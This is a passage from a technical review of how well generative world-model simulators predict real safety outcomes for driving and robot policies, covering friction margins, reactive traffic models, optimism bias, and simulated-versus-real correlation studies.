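O'Mahony and colleagues had earlier built a hybrid, VDAWorld, in which an AI model turns a picture into a simulated scene and chooses a suitable simulator. In *K2V* they abandoned simulators. They write that translating the image into code can introduce mistakes, and that simulators do badly with fluids, soft materials, breakage and complicated contact. The flood and many of the robot hazards involve these. A hybrid therefore suits a braking test much better than a test of whether a robot crushes a paper cup.

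### How much physics a test needs

A simulator doesn't have to get everything right. Kim argues that a world model's internal state should keep what its task requires and may discard the rest. In the Gemini laptop test, the tester didn't need to know how hard the lid pressed on the scissors, because the policy had already failed by leaving them there.

Kim also warns that a model can predict images well while losing distinctions that affect the outcome, and dry and icy roads that look alike are such a case. How much this matters depends on the margin. Suppose the real friction is 0.7 and the car brakes from 15 metres per second:

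| Distance to obstacle | Friction needed to stop in time | Error in friction that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.29 | 59% too low |
| 22 m | 0.52 | 26% too low |
| 17 m | 0.67 | 4% too low |
| 10 m | 1.15 | 64% too high |

A simulator with crude physics correctly predicts whether the policy stops in time when the obstacle is 40 or 10 metres away, but at 17 metres the physics must be very accurate. Safety testers spend much of their effort on such close cases, which search programs like RiskStage tend to select. For these cases, a tester who can set the friction should repeat the run at several values and report the lowest friction at which the policy still stops in time.

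## Whether generated people and traffic behave realistically

Even when a simulator has the right friction, the verdict can depend on what somebody else does. Suppose a policy merges onto a motorway at 24 metres per second, 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30. If the merging car holds its speed, the driver behind has to slow by 6 metres per second to avoid hitting it. The smallest gap between the cars is:

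smallest gap = g − vt − v² / 2a

Here g is the gap at the merge, v is the difference in speed, t is the driver's delay before braking and a is the deceleration. A driver who brakes at 4 metres per second squared after one second avoids the merging car by 1.5 metres. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds hits it. The policy behaved identically in both cases, so whether it passed depended on how the simulated driver behaved.

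Drivers often have to predict how others will react to them. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues count merges, lane changes and turns across oncoming traffic among the hardest situations for self-driving cars because they require such predictions.

### Recordings, traffic models and video models

The simplest way to simulate other road users is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded road users can't respond to the driving policy being tested. If the policy merges where the recorded car didn't, the driver behind keeps going at 30 metres per second and hits the policy's car two seconds later. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ghost effect" for replayed traffic driving into the test car as though it weren't there.

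Even small software changes can cause this problem. Wang Liang of the Chinese robotaxi operator Baidu Apollo gives the example of an update that makes a car change lanes one second earlier (Gasgoo, *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4 Autonomous Driving?*, 2026). Recorded paths are easier to defend over very short periods. Zhang, Cui and colleagues point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) that drivers take about a second to notice something and respond, so other people's movements in the first second would hardly have changed. In the merge, however, the test result depends on what happens after that first second.

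A separate traffic model moves every road user in response to the others, and the video model only draws the result. Some traffic models use rules, such as the intelligent driver model, which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance from whatever is ahead. A tester can make such a driver brake later or follow more closely and then repeat the test. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) criticises rule-based behaviour as unrealistic, and many developers now train traffic models on recorded paths instead. Traffic models usually work from positions and a map, so they can't respond to a glance or a raised hand.

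A video model that generates the traffic itself can use everything in the picture, including the colour of a traffic light. But its task is harder, because a distant car moves across fewer pixels than a near one at the same speed, and cars hide one another. *CausalDrive* generates traffic this way from one front-camera image, the test car's path and a text prompt that describes how people drive. Changing only the prompt can make a driver yield or rush through. The prompt applies to the whole scene, so a tester can't use it to make one particular driver aggressive.

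Simulators can also combine recorded and reactive behavior. According to *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), Wayve's GAIA-4, from August 2026, lets chosen road users react to the test car while the rest of the scene follows the recording.

### Scoring realistic behaviour

The best-known test of traffic models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition. A model simulates each recorded scene 32 times. A program then checks how probable the real outcome was, given the spread of simulated ones. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, list the nine things it compares: speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions, time to collision, distance to the road edge and departures from the road. For each one, the starting point is the average negative log-likelihood over N scenes:

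−(1/N) Σ ln q(what really happened | the scene so far)

Here q is the probability that the model's simulations assign to the real outcome. The realism score is a weighted average of the nine results, and higher is better.

In the ordinary challenge, the traffic model moves every car, including the one a policy would drive in a safety test, so it can make their movements fit together. Schofield and colleagues took that one car out of the model's control and made it repeat its recorded path. They counted a scene as confused if this lowered the realism score by more than 0.05, the gap between the leading model and TrafficBots V1.5 on the challenge's leaderboard at the time.

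| Traffic model | Realism score | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5, retrained | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots for realism but performed much worse when a scene included a car it didn't control, so a developer choosing by realism score would have picked the worse test environment. Even with TrafficBots, a simulated car in one scene did not react when the recorded car ahead stopped at a yellow light, and ran into it.

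SMART was almost unaffected. Schofield and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which it predicted each step only from recorded history, not from its own simulation. They retrained TrafficBots with a similar idea, making a random tenth of the road users follow their recorded paths. This more than halved the number of confused scenes and reduced realism only slightly. These tests were mild because the uncontrolled car repeated a human's recorded driving. A faulty policy might produce confused scenes more often.

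The challenge also scores only some of the road users in each scene, and sometimes leaves out those who affect the test car. For TrafficBots, the score shifted 68 percent more among road users who did affect the test car.

A high realism score says little about rare drivers. Suppose one driver in 200 fails to react to a merge, but a traffic model generates such a driver only once in 2,000 merges. Compared with a perfect model, its average log-likelihood falls by:

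0.005 × ln(0.005 / 0.0005) + 0.995 × ln(0.995 / 0.9995) ≈ 0.007

The real outcomes look only 0.7 percent less likely, a difference that small errors in everyone's speed could easily hide. Yet the model generates a tenth as many of the drivers who cause the crashes. More simulations per scene would help a little, but with 32, even a perfect model would show no inattentive driver in 85 percent of scenes. Testers can insert dangerous drivers, as the search programs described earlier do, but then they need another source for how common such drivers are.

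### The optimism argument

Missing a few bad drivers would make any simulator somewhat too safe. A more specific argument extends the earlier example of the pedestrian who stays on the kerb because the car keeps its speed. It predicts that traffic in a learned simulator will make room for almost anything the policy does:

1. Recordings show mostly interactions that ended well.
2. Recorded drivers usually chose a manoeuvre because it was safe, so a model can treat the manoeuvre as a sign that others will make room.
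3. The model then generates traffic that makes room, even when the policy chose the manoeuvre recklessly.
4. The reckless policy passes.

There is little doubt that driving recordings contain few dangerous situations. *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that safe, ordinary driving dominates open datasets, which makes it hard for learned models to generate challenging scenes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) adds that even the risky moments in these datasets nearly always end safely, because the drivers who record them usually avoid a crash. Companies can partly correct for this. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, NVIDIA searched its recordings for rare situations and gave them extra weight in training.

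The inference from manoeuvre to safety follows from Bayes' rule:

P(room | merge) = P(merge | room) × P(room) / P(merge)

Suppose that half of all drivers would make room for a merging car, and that recorded drivers merge 80 percent of the time when the other driver is making room and 5 percent of the time when she isn't. The other driver then made room in 94 percent of the recorded merges (0.8 × 0.5 / 0.425). A driving policy that merges without looking would find room only half the time. A world model that has learned the 94 percent rate would generate refusals in only 6 percent of that policy's merges, about an eighth as many as it would really meet.

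The error disappears if the model's input includes what the recorded driver saw. The exact condition, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that the recorded action reveals nothing about the world beyond the history the model already has. Otherwise, predicting from the recorded action is not the same as predicting the effect of imposing it. Merging is a bad case for a model with only a front camera, because the recorded driver had looked in the mirror and the merge may be the model's only evidence of what the mirror showed. Side and rear cameras should reduce the problem.

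A model given the robot's whole planned path in advance can also wrongly infer from it that the human will yield. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human's car approached at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot then accelerated hard, which a car in this simulation normally does only when the other one is giving way. A model that treated the robot's whole path as an observation therefore predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers instead imposed the path regardless of what the human did, the human sometimes kept going, and braked much later even when yielding.

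Tang and colleagues also found signs of this in Trajectron++, a model that predicts the paths of real road users. Later parts of the robot's plan affected the model's predictions of what people would do earlier, before they could have seen the robot make those moves. Ordinary accuracy tests don't catch this fault, because the robot's recorded path contains clues about what others did, and a model that uses them scores better. Zeng and Dong list a related problem, "self-delusion", among the faults of driving world models in closed-loop planning. A simulator that receives the plan one short chunk at a time has less of the robot's future path to use, but it can still treat the current action as a clue to what others do.

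### Crashes that the models left out

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests whether video models generate safe endings to drives that actually ended in a crash. The researchers took 100 dashcam clips in which the recording car crashed. They gave each model one image from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took, and people checked whether the generated video contained a collision. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of clips and GEM, another open driving model, in 12 percent. A new model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, did so in 86 percent.

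The difference is far too large to be chance, but it only partly supports the idea that generated drivers make room. In nearly two-thirds of the clips, Vista and GEM avoided the crash because the recording car left its commanded path or because the distance between the vehicles stopped shrinking. Leaving the path is a failure of action-following, which *ACT-Bench* had already found in Vista. A single image also doesn't show how fast the other car is moving. Other road users changed course or vanished in about a quarter of the clips. Some of the clips where the distance stopped shrinking may also show other drivers making room, since they include cars ahead that sped up to match the car behind.

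Whatever the cause, the crash is missing from the generated video, so a tester who checks only the final result would record a pass. However, Vista and GEM are research models from 2024, and newer commercial simulators may do better.

The new model rarely invented crashes in ordinary driving, producing them in 8 percent of calm clips from the accident collection and in no more than 1 percent of clips from nuScenes. A harder test would use near misses, in which someone brakes just in time. Without that test, it's unclear whether the model can distinguish near misses from crashes or just generates a crash in most dangerous situations.

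The same study comes closest to testing whether a reckless choice would pass in simulation. The researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. Each model later generated one video of the van braking and one of it continuing, and a program scored the two. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the scores favoured braking every time with the new model's videos, but in only 30 percent of cases with Vista's. In one of Vista's videos, the van kept moving but never got any closer to the dummy. The experiment had only six trials and compared two actions rather than testing a complete policy in a closed loop. It also did not test whether a policy known to be reckless could pass in a generative simulator and then fail on a track.

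Learned traffic can also make a careful policy look dangerous, as the car that ran into its neighbour at the yellow light would have done. Training a policy in that simulator might even teach it not to stop. Generated traffic can be badly wrong, often in the policy's favour, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed correction that testers could apply to their results.

Training on accident videos is an obvious remedy, but the videos are hard to collect. *SAFER* (2026) points out that correcting a world model's errors requires experience of failures, so its own model learns from others' failures. The accident-trained model also takes 23 seconds to generate 25 frames, which is too slow for large numbers of closed-loop tests.

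Testers can control the car behind with code, instead of relying on the model's prediction, and increase its driver's reaction time until the cars collide. In the merge example, with braking at 4 metres per second squared, they collide when the reaction time reaches 1.25 seconds. Many drivers need about a second to react, so that merge leaves very little margin, even if the generated traffic always makes room.

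### BirdDreams

BirdDreams, which NVIDIA and the South Korean university KAIST published in November 2026, tries to improve the reactions themselves. It generates two videos at once, one showing the street through the front camera and the other showing a simplified view from above, in which roads are lines and vehicles are blocks with a red front and a blue rear. The view from above covers a square about 69 metres wide, centred on the test car. Cars rarely hide one another in this view, and every pixel covers the same distance, about 14 centimetres.

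Two linked transformers, with about 4 billion parameters in total, generate the videos. Attention between them lets the camera view use the positions of the blocks, while the top view can use details such as traffic lights. Seo and colleagues trained them on about 670 hours of driving with labelled road users. For each new chunk of video:

1. The program shifts and rotates the latest top view along the path the test car will take. If the car moves forward 6.9 metres, the picture moves about 48 pixels. The result shows how the scene would look if everyone else stood still.
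2. The transformers use this as a hint and remove noise from both videos together. The movements of other vehicles emerge in this step, and no rule makes anyone yield.
3. The last top view becomes the starting point for the next chunk, so any reaction that has begun carries over.

In the published BirdDreams examples, a crossing car stops when the test car drives on, and another car slows after the test car cuts in front of it. Other road users don't always make room, though. With the same first image and the same path, different random noise led to a crash in one rollout and none in another. These examples don't show how often BirdDreams generates each outcome.

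To compare it with another model, Seo and colleagues had 25 people watch pairs of videos in which the test car departed from its recorded path. The other model was a version of OmniDreams retrained without boxes for surrounding vehicles, and both models received the same road map. Across 375 judgements, people found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams 57 percent of the time and in the OmniDreams version 24 percent, with the rest ties. They also marked what was wrong with the video they liked less:

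| Fault, as a share of all comparisons | OmniDreams version | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
| Missing reaction | 19% | 11% |

The top view clearly helped with impossible motion and unnatural driving. It improved reactions less, and part of that improvement may come from how people recorded faults. They marked faults only in the losing video, and BirdDreams lost 24 percent of comparisons, so its faults had fewer chances to be recorded. A missing reaction was the most common complaint against BirdDreams. People marked one in nearly half of the comparisons it lost, compared with a third of those the OmniDreams version lost.

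Seo and colleagues also measured how well the generated car followed its commanded path. BirdDreams reduced the average error by about 35 percent compared with an OmniDreams version that generates only the camera view, from 5.9 metres to 3.8 on NVIDIA's own clips. The researchers did not compare the generated drivers' reactions with those of real drivers, such as how often people yield at a given gap or how long they take to brake. Viewers can't easily make that comparison by eye. They can recognise a car that slides sideways, but would struggle to tell whether 94 percent of drivers make room when only half should. The researchers also did not test a driving policy in BirdDreams.

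BirdDreams normally starts from one front-camera image, so in the motorway merge, a car approaching from behind is missing unless the model happens to generate it. A tester can add the car by starting from an edited top view instead, but BirdDreams still determines how that car is driven.

### People near robots

Robot tests face a similar problem at much closer range. A hand reaching out at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in a fifth of a second, and a child may grab at the gripper because it is moving. Google DeepMind's Veo simulator receives the robot's future poses but no instructions for the person, so the model determines whether a hand stays still, reaches for the same block or jerks away. If people in the training recordings mostly kept their hands clear while the arm moved, the model could learn to generate still hands whenever the arm moves. Developers can't safely fix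 this by recording children grabbing at powerful robots.

Research on optimism in robot simulators has focused on whether tasks succeed. *MiraBench* (2026) had people label generated clips for success that the robot's actions did not justify. They found or suspected it in 83.3 percent of clips from DreamDojo-2B, 62.1 percent from Happy Horse and 3.4 percent from Wan2.1-14B. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only about 30 clips per model, but they show that optimism varies greatly between models. These figures cover the robot's tasks, not the behavior of people nearby. A model that correctly shows a gripper missing a cup may still generate a child who never reaches for the cup. Testers can script the reach in a physics-based simulator and vary its timing and speed, but they then have to think of the unexpected behavior themselves.

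## Whether simulated results predict real ones

Errors in steering, friction or traffic matter to a tester only if they change the results. The most direct check is to run the same policies in the simulator and in reality and compare. Suppose a developer has two policies for a robot arm that tidies a kitchen. The comparison could support any of these claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

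- Policy A does better than policy B in the simulator, and also in a real kitchen.
- Policy A puts the cup away in 80 percent of simulated attempts, and in about 80 percent of real ones.
- Policy A hits a person's hand in one particular simulated scene, and would hit it in the same scene in a real kitchen.

Most published studies test whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as on the real robot. A developer choosing which policy to test on the real robot needs only that ranking, but someone deciding whether the robot may work next to people needs to know about the hand.

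### Two measures of agreement

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which shows how closely the predicted success rates follow the real ones along a straight line. For n policies with real rates Rᵢ and predicted rates Pᵢ, which average R̄ and P̄:

r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √( Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)² )

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. A negative value means that policies that do better in reality tend to do worse in the simulator.

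The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures mistakes in the ranking. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest real difference among them. The MMRV is the average of these differences:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ )

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0. The penalty for swapping two policies grows with the difference in their performance.

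Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the simulator predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.1. The largest violation is 0 for the best policy and 0.1 for each of the others, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.84. Both figures look respectable, although every prediction is at least 0.15 too low. Subtracting 0.2 from all three predictions would leave both figures unchanged.

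The correlation also depends on which policies the tester picks. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to how good the policies are, then approximately:

r ≈ s / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the real success rates and e is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. If e is about 5 percentage points, the correlation is 0.98 for a mixed group of policies where s is 25 points. It drops to 0.51 for successive versions of one policy where s is 3 points, and developers spend much of their time choosing between such versions.

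### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* compares simulated results with more than 1,600 trials on physical two-armed robots. The eight policies are all versions of one model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, which was trained on a year of demonstrations by human operators. The five tasks include putting grapes into a compartment of a box and putting a snack bar into a lunch bag's pocket.

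For the main comparison, the researchers prepared 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They varied the object positions, clutter and backdrop, and also reworded, misspelled or translated the instructions. People scored each 8-second closed-loop rollout as a success or a failure.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates rose roughly linearly with the real ones but were lower, perhaps because errors in how the video showed contact caused attempts to fail that would have worked on real robots. In the physical trials, a success rate near 50 percent, measured over 80 trials, has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so those trials could not have established the order of closely matched policies either.

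The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They made each change with an image editor for the simulator and built a matching scene on a real table. For the policy that had done best on the ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. Tests on the real robot confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06 across the types of change. The predicted success rates were again too low. A correlation across so few types of change is weak evidence by itself, but the predicted order can help a developer decide what training data to collect next.

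When the researchers compared five policies under each change, the predictions tracked the real results well for the cloth and the toys. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that they could hardly be ranked. One reason may be that the robot went for objects it knew from training. In the generated videos, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a familiar banana instead. The researchers don't report how often the real robot made the same mistake.

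The eight policies are so closely related that the result may not hold for other kinds. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video model.

### Other comparisons with real robots

Several studies from 2026 report even higher correlations. The video company Runway tested its simulator on eight policies for one robot arm. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, had about ten people grade each of 1,450 rollouts for progress towards the goal. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* also covers eight policies and uses an AI model as the judge. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) covers six policies. *PlayWorld*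 (2026) covers 18 policies, which its researchers deliberately trained on demonstrations that varied in number and quality.

| Study | Policies | Simulated rollouts | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* | 8 | 4,188 | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 540 | 0.983 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | 1,450 | 0.95 |
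| *PlayWorld* | 18 | 900 | 0.877 |

The top three rows all rely on RoboArena, a shared programme of tests on physical robot arms, so they are not independent confirmations. RoboArena's policies also differ widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Runway's graders identified the best and worst policies correctly but misordered some of the six in between. The mistakes involved policies of similar quality, so the MMRV was only 0.033.

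The 0.983 comes from an easier test than a closed-loop one. The researchers gave the world model the starting image and the sequence of actions the policy had taken in the matching real session. The policy never saw a generated image, so it couldn't react to a flaw in one. A developer with a new policy has no such sequence, because the policy has not yet run on a real robot.

In WorldGym, an earlier simulator, the policy does react to the generated images. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes the first version, which ranked policies in the same order as a physics-based simulator. The later version compares three policies' simulated results with their results on real robots across 17 tasks. PaperNotes' summary of that version, *WorldGym*, gives a correlation of 0.78. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the test in five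 other world models and pools the results into 51 policy-task pairs.

When results from several tasks are pooled, simulated and real success rates can correlate strongly even if the simulator ranks the policies wrongly on every task. Suppose policy A really succeeds in 90 percent of attempts at an easy task and 30 percent at a hard one, while policy B succeeds in 80 and 20 percent. A simulator predicts 80 and 20 percent for A, and 90 and 30 percent for B. It ranks the worse policy first on both tasks, but the correlation over the four pairs of simulated and real rates is 0.95, because it correctly predicts that both policies do much better on the easy task.

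### A test with much poorer agreement

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by calculating the correlation across policies separately for each task and then averaging. It ran five policies on 20 tasks for two-armed robots, 50 times each, in seven world models, and compared the results with those from RoboTwin, a physics-based simulator. It also ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time to see how much the results varied by chance.

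| Compared with the first RoboTwin runs | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of where policies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Second RoboTwin runs | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 |

Only DW05 would have helped much in choosing a policy for a given task. In DreamDojo, policies that did better in reality tended to score worse. Repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, so chance can't explain such poor results.

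Ctrl-World's score is surprising because *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* cites it as evidence that world models can predict real performance on the tasks they were trained for. The stricter calculation may partly explain the score, since averaging a policy's results over many tasks can cancel out errors on individual tasks. Three of the five policies are also the same model trained on different amounts of data, which makes them harder to tell apart than RoboArena's. Finally, Zhang and colleagues ran other people's simulators, while researchers in the studies with the highest correlations mostly tested simulators they had built and tuned themselves.

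These models may do better against real robots than the poor scores suggest, because a video model may imitate a real kitchen better than it imitates a physics-based simulator. But the scores do show that a good result for one simulator is no evidence for another. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which compares seven world models over more than 324,000 rollouts, likewise finds that reliability depends on the training data, the model's memory and how it receives actions.

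### Success rates that are too low or too high

Veo's robot simulator underestimates success, which is at least a cautious error, but other simulators overestimate it. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), policies made more progress in both world models tested than on the real robot, although the researchers ran only five real trials for each policy and task. *ProWorld* found the same for weak policies, even after its developers added recordings of failures.

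Quevedo and colleagues found both errors in one simulator. It underestimated the policy whose recordings were in its training data and overestimated policies whose actions were unfamiliar. It still ranked the policies correctly in their tests. But if a familiar policy that really succeeds 60 percent of the time scores 50 percent in simulation, and an unfamiliar one that really succeeds 50 percent of the time scores 60, a developer will choose the wrong one. This is also a safety concern because the error favours the policy whose actions are least represented in the training data.

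Video models can overestimate success by turning a failed grasp into a successful one. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduces this error by training the model on what would have happened after different actions. According to the best-fitting line, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time in RoboTwin, again the reference, appears to succeed about 18 percent of the time with the ordinary model and about 9 percent with DreamTrue. The average error fell from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. These figures come from only ten recorded action sequences for each combination of policy, task and difficulty.

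An error of 7 percentage points is tolerable when comparing a policy that succeeds 40 percent of the time with one that succeeds 70 percent of the time. It is much too large for evaluating a policy that is nearly ready for use, because one that really fails 2 percent of the time could appear to fail 9 percent of the time or never.

The same model can also overestimate success in one test and underestimate it in another. *MiraBench* found or suspected unjustified success in most of the clips it examined from DreamDojo-2B. But when Zhang and colleagues tested policies on putting tins of soup and tomato sauce in a basket, DreamDojo showed them failing to grasp the soup in at least 98 percent of rollouts, compared with 18 to 36 percent in the reference simulator. Anyone correcting a biased simulator therefore needs real trials from the conditions in which they will use it.

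### OmniDreams and a reconstruction simulator

For driving, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares OmniDreams with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator. Four policies each drove through 501 recorded scenes for 20 seconds per scene, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order when collisions and departures from the road were counted together. The best was a driving model that NVIDIA had built from OmniDreams, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, then with two, then with one.

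NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy of the real world" for testing policies. The company reasons that NuRec is accurate near the recorded route, that the test counts incidents only there, and that OmniDreams' results agree with NuRec's.

The agreement between the simulators is evidence, but NVIDIA didn't measure how well NuRec's results match those on real roads. The two tests also shared almost everything except the images, including AlpaSim, which moved the cars and the traffic in both. If AlpaSim's simulated brakes grip too well, or its traffic doesn't react to a merging car, both tests will contain the same error and their results will still agree. The comparison therefore shows that the policies respond similarly to the two sets of images.

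The comparison also shows this only close to the recorded route, because an incident counts only if the car is within 4 metres of it. The late swerve in the earlier pedestrian example carries a car about 4 metres sideways, so a crash at the end of a slightly harder swerve would not count. The rule is reasonable for NuRec, whose images deteriorate farther from the route. But developers want a generative simulator mainly for cases where the car leaves the recorded route, and the comparison provides no evidence about those.

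The ranking was also easy to predict. Three of the four policies are one model with progressively fewer cameras, and almost any usable simulator should show that losing cameras makes driving worse. Given that order, a simulator that placed the remaining policy at random would match NuRec's ranking one time in four, compared with one time in 24 if it ordered all four at random. The policy built from OmniDreams may have an advantage inside OmniDreams, but it also came first in NuRec.

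### Plans made on real and generated images

Comparing simulated images with real ones avoids relying on a second simulator. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), from Toyota and the University of North Texas, gave a driving policy original camera images and the versions that their OmniDreams simulation produced. The endpoints of the policy's four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres, which is very small compared with the 52 metres a car would travel in that time at 13 metres per second. The policy's decision to go or stop was the same on 99.0 percent of frames.

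The remaining 1 percent could still matter because a policy that replans every 0.53 seconds makes about 37 plans in a 20-second rollout. If each plan had an independent 1 percent chance of a wrong decision, 31 percent of rollouts would contain at least one. The next plan might correct the error, but a car moving at 13 metres per second would travel 6.9 metres before then. The disagreements probably also cluster in the difficult scenes that safety testers choose.

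Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the simulation caused failures of its own. When they made the simulated car follow the human driver's recorded path, it completed all 90 test events. This is a good check for false alarms, but it can't reveal missed crashes because the human driver didn't crash. The events lasted only four seconds, to keep the images free of distortion, and the other road users followed their recorded paths.

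After further training, the policy's success rate in these 90 events rose from 82.2 to 95.2 percent in OmniDreams. The researchers did not repeat the events on a real road. The similar plans make the improvement more believable, but they are plans for individual images, while the success rate also depends on how the car moves and what other road users do.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that Wayve also presents GAIA-3 as a tool for testing policies. The fivefold fall in rejected tests that James reported lets Wayve use more of the scenes it generates, but it doesn't show how often a car that passes those tests would also pass on the road. To measure this, Wayve would have to run the same versions of its policy in GAIA-3 and in real cars and compare the results.

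### Predicting a particular failure

A simulator can match a policy's real success rate exactly and still fail to show which scenes are dangerous. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 real scenes and in 10 of the 100 simulated copies. If the simulated failures fell at random, only about one would be in a scene where the policy also fails in reality. The tester would miss about nine real failures and investigate about nine that happen only in simulation.

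Several of the robot studies began their real and simulated trials from the same scenes, so researchers could count how many scenes led to failure in both. A fair count would need repeated real trials of each scene, because a robot doesn't always do the same thing twice. If a policy succeeds half the time in a scene, two real trials will agree only half the time, and no simulator could predict the result of one trial any better. The tester needs to know whether the robot often fails in the simulator in the same scenes where it often fails in reality.

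A policy's rate of dangerous failures may also be unrelated to its success rate. A policy that touches a person's hand once in 200 attempts can succeed as often as one that does so once in 2,000. In *MANIGUARD*, simulated rates closely tracked real ones for task success but not for safety violations. The high correlations for generative simulators are for success or progress, so they don't show whether these simulators can predict the rate of dangerous failures. Google DeepMind's few confirmed red-teaming cases don't show this either.

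Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether world models reproduce real failures. Human experts labelled what went wrong in each failed rollout and at which stage. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of the reference rollouts and while placing a block in 16 percent. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 percent. A developer relying on DreamDojo would therefore try to improve placing, although the policy failed more often at grasping. Even DW05, which correlated best with the reference rollouts on success, showed almost no correlation with them on where the policies failed.

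The researchers also tested a real humanoid robot, Unitree's G1, which swept up trash and collected clothes. They sorted failures into poor planning, such as choosing the wrong object, and poor execution, such as dropping the correct one. Averaged over both tasks, the six world models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 9 to 24 percentage points, compared with 16 to 34 points for the seven models on RoboTwin. The correlations for where policies failed ranged from −0.25 to 0.48 across models and tasks. These correlations are rough because each task had only four policies, but they give little reason to trust the simulated failures.

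*PlayWorld* reports more encouraging results. It labelled how policies failed on the real robot and in the simulator, and found that the two distributions matched closely. The model learned from robots that played with objects on their own, which presumably gave it many more failed grasps and dropped objects than successful demonstrations would have. That fits the improvement *ProWorld* gained from adding failures.

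Safety testers often need to know where success turns into failure, such as how close a hand can be to the block before the gripper touches it. Zhang and colleagues looked for these boundaries by moving, turning or resizing one object in small steps. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 percentage points. They remeasured each difference with fresh runs, then ran both conditions in each world model.

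In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all 60 pairs and seven models, 400 of the 420 predicted changes were too small.

Part of that result follows from the choice of pairs. When the true fall is 100 points, any error in the predicted fall must make it smaller. A simulator can also predict too small a change because it is too pessimistic. In another test, turning a book by 10 degrees reduced success from 100 to 70 percent, while three world models predicted zero success in both positions. Whether the simulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic, a tester who sees no change learns nothing about where the boundary lies. Accuracy also varied with the type of change. Ctrl-World predicted the right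 direction for 76 percent of changes in size but only 36 percent of rotations, so a good result on one type is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

The way testers score rollouts can miss a dangerous event even when the world model generates it correctly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* follows WorldGym's code and shows its AI judge only the first, twentieth and fortieth frames of each rollout. Those frames are usually enough to see whether a cup ended up in the sink. But if the gripper hit somebody's hand at the tenth frame and moved away before the twentieth, the judge would still record a success.

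## Telling the simulator's errors from the agent's

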